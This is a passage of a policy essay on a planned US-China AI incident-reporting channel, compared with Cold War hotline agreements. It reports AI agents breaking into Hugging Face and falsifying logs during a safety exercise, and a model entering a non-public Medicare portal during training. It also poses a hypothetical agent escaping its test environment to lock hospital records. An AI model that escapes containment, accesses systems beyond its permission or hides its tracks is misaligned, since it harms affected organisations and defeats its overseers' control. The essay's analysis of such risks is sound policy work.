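Chips are central to the rivalry because developers need huge numbers of them to train and run the strongest models. Washington already required licenses for sales to China, and the best chip a Chinese buyer could legally buy was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Chinese companies had got around this by renting computing power in data centers abroad, and the November measures were meant to close that route as well. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

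He saw no conflict between the chip limits and the promise on human control. He argued that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Cold War negotiators treated accident prevention and weapons as separate issues in much the same way.

The Chinese minerals in question (gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials) are used in semiconductors and weapons. China's ban on selling them to American military users stayed in force throughout. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who thinks the two-month extension of the suspension roughly matches the trade truce, which is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

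That date matters for the AI dialogue because Bessent and He run both the dialogue and the trade talks. The hotline and the accident measures of 1971 went ahead only after negotiators had separated them from larger deals, whereas the AI dialogue has developed within the trade talks. This helps in practice, because the two men already know each other and meet often. But if the truce collapses, the meetings where officials would work out the channel's rules could also stop, since neither September text separates them from the truce.

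Chinese advisers also objected to slowing AI development. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, published essays urging more caution. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the idea that week, according to DonanımHaber's *Chinese Experts Oppose OpenAI and Anthropic's Call to Slow AI Development*, a Turkish report. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development came before everything else. The experts still favored working with the United States on safety. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.

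### What nobody has decided

Cold War negotiators took from 1963 to 1976 to settle the rules for emergency messages between Washington and Moscow. The United States and China have settled almost no such rules for AI.

| Question | What Washington and Moscow agreed | AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which events call for a message? | Events that could create a risk of nuclear war (1971) | "Incidents" in both texts; "serious" ones according to Bessent |
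| What kind of link is it? | Typed text, on specified circuits (1963) | Not stated |
| Who runs it? | Agencies that each government chose (1963) | Not stated |
| What goes into an alert? | Six notices written out in advance (1976) | Not stated |
| Must the other side reply? | Yes, urgently, if the message is a question (1976) | Not stated |

The threshold is the hardest of these to settle, and proposals for it differ. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.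 The Australian case would not meet Triolo's either, because the portal was in neither country.

A low reporting threshold would produce many messages, most of them about minor intrusions. These would give the operators practice, as treaty notices did at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but they would also regularly expose American companies' mistakes to Beijing. A high threshold would protect the companies, but it would let a government decide that an embarrassing failure had not been serious enough to report, as both sides did with their false alarms.

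Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will not report an attack it ordered but might report one by criminals, in which case it would matter whose model they had used. Bessent spoke of each side's own models, but Chinese companies publish many of theirs for anyone to download. If a gang in a third country used one of these models to attack an American bank, it is unclear whether Beijing would know about it or owe Washington a warning.

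Triolo thought the channel would need some technical people working on it full time, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise American officials might learn of an accident at an American company from the newspapers, as Brezhnev learned of the 1979 false alarm.

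They would also need time to find out what had happened. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A warning from the country that owned the models could have arrived about a week after the damage. The victim may know first, so countries would need to be able to use the channel to ask "is this yours?" as well as to admit responsibility.

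To be useful, an alert also has to tell the receiving side enough to protect its own systems, such as which model was involved, what it was doing and which weakness it had used. But a description of the weakness could help others attack anyone who has not yet fixed it, and a description of the model would reveal what the sender's best systems can do. Triolo expected the channel's survival in a bad period to depend on how well it protected such information. The two governments could write some notices in advance, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1976, and leave the technical details for a second message.

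The two governments have not promised to answer, either. China declined the American defense secretary's call about the balloon in 2023, and it could do the same with a question about an AI agent unless the channel carries text. Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, and the presidents have had their own link since 1998 that they could use in that case.

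## What the Cold War record predicts for AI

Washington and Beijing have yet to write most of the rules for their AI incident channel. The Cold War agreements suggest how such rules develop, and six of their patterns are specific enough that later events could contradict them.

### Six predictions

| Prediction from the Cold War | US-China record on AI, early December 2026 | What would count against it |
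|---|---|---|
| Agreement follows a frightening incident | Fits in part: the channel followed the summer's break-ins, but the leaders had agreed on talks in May | A serious incident between the two countries that leads to no new rules |
| It covers communication and conduct, not capability | Fits | A joint limit on chips, training or the release of models |
| It reveals little about either side's systems | No evidence yet, because no alert format exists | Regular exchange of test results on unreleased models |
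| Specialists run it | Does not fit so far: the treasury secretary and a vice premier lead the talks | A channel that works well with trade officials in charge |
| It survives bad relations only if both sides value it | No evidence yet | A channel that one side neglects but keeps open through a crisis over Taiwan |
| The race goes on | Fits | Either government slowing its AI program because of the agreement |

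The matches in the table are weak evidence. Anyone choosing Cold War patterns in December 2026 already knows what Trump and Xi announced in September, and may choose the patterns that match it. The four Cold War agreements also aren't independent tests, because the same two governments made all of them. Predictions that nobody can check yet are better tests.

The link between scares and agreements is loose. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they signed INCSEA five years after the *Walker* collisions and agreed on the risk reduction centers nearly eight years after the false alarm of November 1979. After the collision off Hainan in 2001, the United States and China took more than thirteen years to agree on rules for encounters. When rivals frighten each other every few years, any agreement they sign will follow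 a recent scare, whether or not the scare caused it. A stricter version of the prediction is that a scare speeds up a proposal officials already have. The hotline fits, because both governments had included better communications in their draft disarmament treaties before October 1962. The AI channel also fits, because researchers had been proposing it for at least three years.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council is gloomier, predicting in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that fatal AI mistakes will keep happening until a catastrophic one forces governments to think again. He wants them to work through possible cases before then. But none of the scares that led to the Cold War agreements was a catastrophe. Two sailors died in the *Ark Royal* collision, and the false alarms killed nobody.

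AI accident prevention has so far stayed separate from limits on capability. The American proposal for an alert system, which Bessent put to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The next proposals are rules of conduct, and the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two of them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare as well. Like INCSEA's ban on mock attacks, either rule would restrict what a government does with its systems but leave it free to improve them.

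The choice of officials looks like the clearest failure of the Cold War pattern, but it may be too early to say. In the Cold War, politicians usually opened the talks, and engineers and naval officers then worked out the details. Xiao suggests that the two governments begin by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which would bring in people who know the subject. If Treasury officials are still staffing the channel a year after it opens, the pattern will have failed.

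The prediction about bad relations can easily become circular, because one can always explain a channel's survival or failure afterward by how much each side valued it. To avoid this, someone has to judge beforehand how much each side values the channel, for instance by looking at who starts the messages. China waited eleven years to place its first call on the defense telephone line, so an observer could have guessed that Beijing might not pick up after the balloon incident. For the AI channel, the useful sign will be whether China ever sends the first message. The trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, may provide an early test.

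The safest of the six predictions is that the race will continue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the improvement in relations as fragile, partly because of the chip restrictions Washington announced just before the Shenzhen summit. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology needed watching.

### Who knows what happened

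The people who understood the false alarm in November 1979 worked for the government that had to explain it, whereas AI experts usually work for companies. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

The Australian break-in is an example of this gap. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australian officials could presumably check their own logs to see what the model had opened, but only OpenAI could explain why it was there, and the officials had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

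Companies can also help each other without asking their governments. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. This didn't need approval from Washington or Beijing, and it has no Cold War equivalent.

### An accident that looks like an attack

A nuclear false alarm was resolved within half an hour, when no missiles arrived. An AI accident does real damage, and waiting does not show whether it was intentional. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) worry in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that governments will increasingly read system failures as hostile intent. Sisson adds that a third party might have taken control of the system, so even its owner could be wrong about what it was doing.

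An AI accident usually leaves a government more time to decide than a Cold War missile warning did. A president who saw missiles on a screen had only minutes, because waiting could cost him the ability to respond, whereas a government whose hospitals have lost their records can wait a week and still retaliate. There is less time when nuclear command networks are attacked, which Sisson and Jiang think could leave a government only minutes to judge, or when a machine responds without human approval. CNAS (2022) noted that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but that some shipboard defense systems did not. Jiang warns that automated exchanges in cyberspace could also escalate too quickly for people to step in.

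The victim has to guess at intent, so it matters a great deal whether the responsible government sends a warning before the victim traces the source. Suppose a government has suffered damage from a foreign AI system and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that the responsible government sends such a warning after 60 of every 100 accidents, while an attacker falsely claims an accident in only 5 of every 100 attacks, since the warning would give him away. Then 60 of every 65 warnings are honest, and a victim who receives one can be about 92 percent sure that the damage was an accident.

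If the victim has to ask, all 100 innocent governments say they ordered nothing, and so do 95 of the 100 guilty ones. The denial is true in 100 cases out of 195, or 51 percent, so the victim learns almost nothing from it. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases would remain under most reasonable changes to them. CIA analysts relied on similar reasoning in 1961, when they expected a rival to believe a warning about a single escaped missile. A warning's advantage over a denial would shrink if attackers learned to exploit it. With 30 false warnings instead of 5, only two in three warnings would be honest.

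### When building the system is the danger

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and into the Australian portal during training and evaluation, so both accidents happened while the company was developing its systems. A government could lock a warhead in a silo and keep making more at the same speed, but with AI, some of the danger comes from the work that improves the systems. A more capable agent is presumably also better at getting out.

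Whether companies can still prevent these accidents without limiting capability depends on what causes them. If agents escape because companies connect their tests to the internet and monitor them carelessly, the remedy is better conduct. A company could seal off its test environment, monitor the traffic and stop any run that behaves strangely, then go on to build a stronger model. Similarly, captains under INCSEA kept farther away from each other while both fleets kept adding ships.

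Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay of 22 November, quoted by VOA, that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter and more capable than people. If he is right, no rule about test environments will be enough, and only the decision whether to build such systems will matter. The incidents so far support the case for better conduct more directly, because they involved agents that people were able to find and stop. They are weak evidence about much stronger systems.

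Accident risk was never fully separate from the arms race in the Cold War either. MIRVs gave both sides more reason to fire on a doubtful warning, and none of the accident-prevention agreements dealt with them. With AI, the share of accident risk that such agreements cannot address may be larger, though nobody knows by how much.

A proposal that combines accident prevention with limits on the competition also invites suspicion. The limit on submarine patrols that Semenov proposed in 1970 was nominally meant to prevent accidents, but it would have kept American submarines away from their targets. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that the incident system could become a basis for agreeing on the pace of AI development, and reports that China is less keen because slowing down could hamper its companies. A country that is behind will naturally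 see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it behind.

### What a warning gives away

A missile launch notice revealed little, since the other side's satellites would have seen the launch anyway. An AI warning can reveal something a rival had no other way to learn. A government that reported hundreds of agents working together to break into a company and falsifying the logs afterwards would also reveal that its best models could do this. In the Hugging Face case, a warning would have given away little, because OpenAI later published a technical report that anyone in Beijing could read. A warning about a secret military system would give away more.

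Grieco's formula shows how this affects a government's choice. Suppose the channel gives each side a safety gain of b, and the rival gains an additional d because it learns something from the alerts. The channel is then worth U = b − kd to the side that gains less, where k is how much that side cares about the gap. That side will sign only if k is below b/d, which is 2.5 when b = 5 and d = 2.

The two governments can move this limit by deciding what an alert contains. The numbers below are invented, but they have a plausible order.

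| What the alert contains | b | d | The government signs if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident, time, whether it is still going on | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| The same, with what the agent did and how to block it | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The same, with full logs and the model's test results | 5.5 | 5 | 1.1 |

The shortest alert provides a fifth less safety than the middle version, but a government that cares three times as much about the gap with its rival will still sign it. Rivals would therefore probably choose a short alert even if a longer one made both of them safer. Similarly, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

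Even after signing, a government has to decide at each incident whether to send the alert, and the balance may be different each time. If reporting a minor intrusion brings the sender 0.5 in safety and teaches the rival something worth 1 more than that, the sender will keep quiet unless its k is below 0.5. If an agent has crippled a hospital and the victim may retaliate, a warning could be worth 5 to the sender, who will then send it as long as k is below 5. So governments would report the most dangerous incidents and leave out most of the others. They might not report even a dangerous incident once the danger had passed. In late 1979 a report to Moscow would have brought Washington little safety and certain embarrassment, and Washington sent none.

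### Two ideas of danger

The formula so far assumes that both sides gain the same b, so they fear accidents equally, but they may not. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, mainly wanted to avoid missing a real attack. A 2020 edition of a Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, treats missiles on high alert as a necessary step and hardly mentions false alarms. Both the analysis and the textbook are several years old, and engineers' papers may not reflect what leaders fear.

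Beijing also has a fear that Washington doesn't share. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* reports that the Chinese government is concerned that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information. A Chinese official might therefore consider it a serious incident if an American chatbot spread banned political material, while an American official would consider it free speech. Bessent said that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" and thought they had only recently understood the risk.

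Xiao believes the American and Chinese governments are moving closer together. She points to American orders on AI security in June 2026 and to a July speech in Shanghai in which Xi urged countries to keep AI under human control. This matters because Nye found that Washington and Moscow cooperated most where they agreed about the danger.

If one government fears the danger more than the other, it gains more from the channel, even if the alerts reveal nothing. Suppose the channel is worth 5 to Washington and only 2 to Beijing, and both know it. Washington then gains 3 more than Beijing, so Beijing's U is 2 − 3k, and it will sign only if k is below two-thirds or it gets something else in return. The obvious request would be chips, and the channel would then depend on the hardest question in the relationship. Beijing did agree to the channel in September, which suggests either that it takes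 the danger more seriously than this example assumes or that it expects to give up very little.

### A hospital network goes down

Chan's example of a serious incident, an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, is a good test of the 1971 rules. The rules would not literally apply because they cover nuclear incidents, but we can adapt them by replacing the nuclear weapon with an AI agent and the risk of nuclear war with the risk of a serious conflict.

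Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for weaknesses in software. One night the agent gets out of its test environment, enters a hospital network in a Chinese province through a supplier's server, and locks the patient records. By morning the hospitals are turning ambulances away.

The hospital staff notice first. They assume that criminals want a ransom and call the local authorities, who call Beijing. Investigators follow the traffic to a rented server in a third country, and by Wednesday they have traced it to an American address, but they don't know who was using it or why. The company knows nothing yet. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. At that speed, this company will find out the following Monday.

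Article 2 of the 1971 agreement places the duty to warn on the country that owns the weapon, so Washington must report the accident and make the agent harmless. But Washington will learn of the accident only if the company tells it. Because Beijing has detected something unidentified, Article 3 requires it to tell Washington if it thinks the event could lead to a conflict. Under the 1971 rules, then, Beijing will probably ask Washington about the event several days before Washington warns Beijing.

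Beijing may hesitate to ask, because if the outage is an American attack, asking would reveal that it worked. This was a serious dilemma for a government whose missile warning system was failing, but it is a minor one here because the effects are already public, with ambulances visible across the province.

A useful question would include when the outage began, what kind of system it hit, what address the traffic came from and whether the agent was still spreading. It would request an urgent answer, as the American and Soviet coded messages of 1976 did. It would leave out how the investigators had traced the traffic.

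The first American reply is the most likely to go wrong. The White House knows it did not order an attack and will be tempted to say that the United States had nothing to do with it. If the company then comes forward on Monday, the denial will look like a lie. The 1976 rules asked only for a quick reply with whatever the government knew. Under the same rules, Washington would say that it had ordered no operation against the hospitals, did not yet know whether an American company was involved, and would write again by a fixed time. On Monday it would report that the company had shut down an agent that escaped from a test, and would list the addresses and files the Chinese should look for. Beijing would then say whether any copies were still running.

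The equipment hardly matters in this case, because finding the cause took a week and an embassy could have delivered each message in a few hours. A law requiring companies to monitor their tests closely and report an escape immediately would help much more. If the company noticed the escape on the first night, Washington's warning could reach Beijing on Tuesday, before anyone there had traced the attack. With the invented numbers above, that would raise Beijing's confidence that the attack was an accident from 51 to 92 percent. The equipment would matter more if an agent kept copying itself from one hospital to the next, because a list of addresses would be far more useful on Tuesday morning than on Tuesday night.

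Jiang's protection for healthcare would also help, although it would not prevent an accident. If both governments had credibly promised never to attack hospitals, Beijing might initially consider an accident four times as likely as an attack. A denial would then leave it about 81 percent sure it was an accident, even without a warning.

A harder case would be criminals in a third country using an open Chinese model to build an agent that shuts down an American hospital. The 1971 rules assume that a weapon has an owner who can recognize it and disarm it. Beijing might truthfully say that the agent was not its own and that it could not stop it, but many Americans would not believe this. The attack would be in the news within hours, so the president would face demands to retaliate long before anyone had found the criminals.

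### What the channel could lead to

The Cold War accident agreements do not seem to have brought arms limits closer, so there is little Cold War support for people who see the channel as a first step toward limits. Abiri, for example, wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, and Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

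But the AI channel might do better than the hotline here, because a report that an agent had escaped from a test would naturally lead to questions about how the company had secured the test. After several such reports, officials on both sides would know a good deal about each other's safeguards and would need to do little more to agree on minimum safeguards. A message about a false alarm gave officials no similar reason to discuss the number of warheads on a missile.

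Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks instead that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Grieco's terms, a close race raises k, because each side thinks a small extra gain for its rival could decide the outcome. McGuire still expects the talks to help both governments understand the risks.

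McGuire may be right about 2026, but such a limit can change. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik without a deal on deep cuts. Fourteen months later, after a change in Soviet policy that few people had foreseen, they signed the INF Treaty. A similar change in Beijing or Washington would make McGuire's estimate out of date, though nobody can plan on one.

A harsher view is that the channel is a cover for racing, since leaders under pressure to regulate AI can point to a hotline and a dialogue instead. The timing gives this view some support. The September announcement came after weeks of calls for stricter rules, and Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" a day after the White House published its list.

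But that remark is also evidence against a cover, because a leader who wanted to hide a race would be unlikely to boast about winning it. The announcement did not quiet the critics either. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A better test is whether each government makes its own companies report accidents. A government that only wanted to appear cooperative would have no reason to pass such a law, since it would annoy the companies and reveal embarrassing facts. If the channel opens and neither country has a reporting rule, the suspicion that it is a cover will be much stronger.

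The fourth position is to accept the channel but reject any binding agreement. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, took this position before the May summit in *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", which cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, the other members had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons program. R Street argues that an AI treaty would be worse, because nobody can measure AI the way they can measure a ship's tonnage, and a research program that breaks the rules looks the same as one that keeps them.

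This is a good argument against an unverified limit on AI, since the honest side would fall behind and might not find out. It is much weaker against an incident channel. Both treaties restricted weapons, but a promise to report accidents doesn't limit what either side can build, and a government that breaks it only hides an embarrassing accident. R Street itself would welcome crisis channels, and it praises the Washington-Moscow hotline for keeping adversaries in contact.

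The hotline required a signed agreement, however, because the two governments had to settle its cables, costs and languages in writing. R Street more usefully objects that Beijing sent diplomats without technical knowledge to the talks under Biden, and that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI. Diplomats and Treasury officials could agree to have a channel, but they would need technical help to decide what an alert about an escaped agent should contain.
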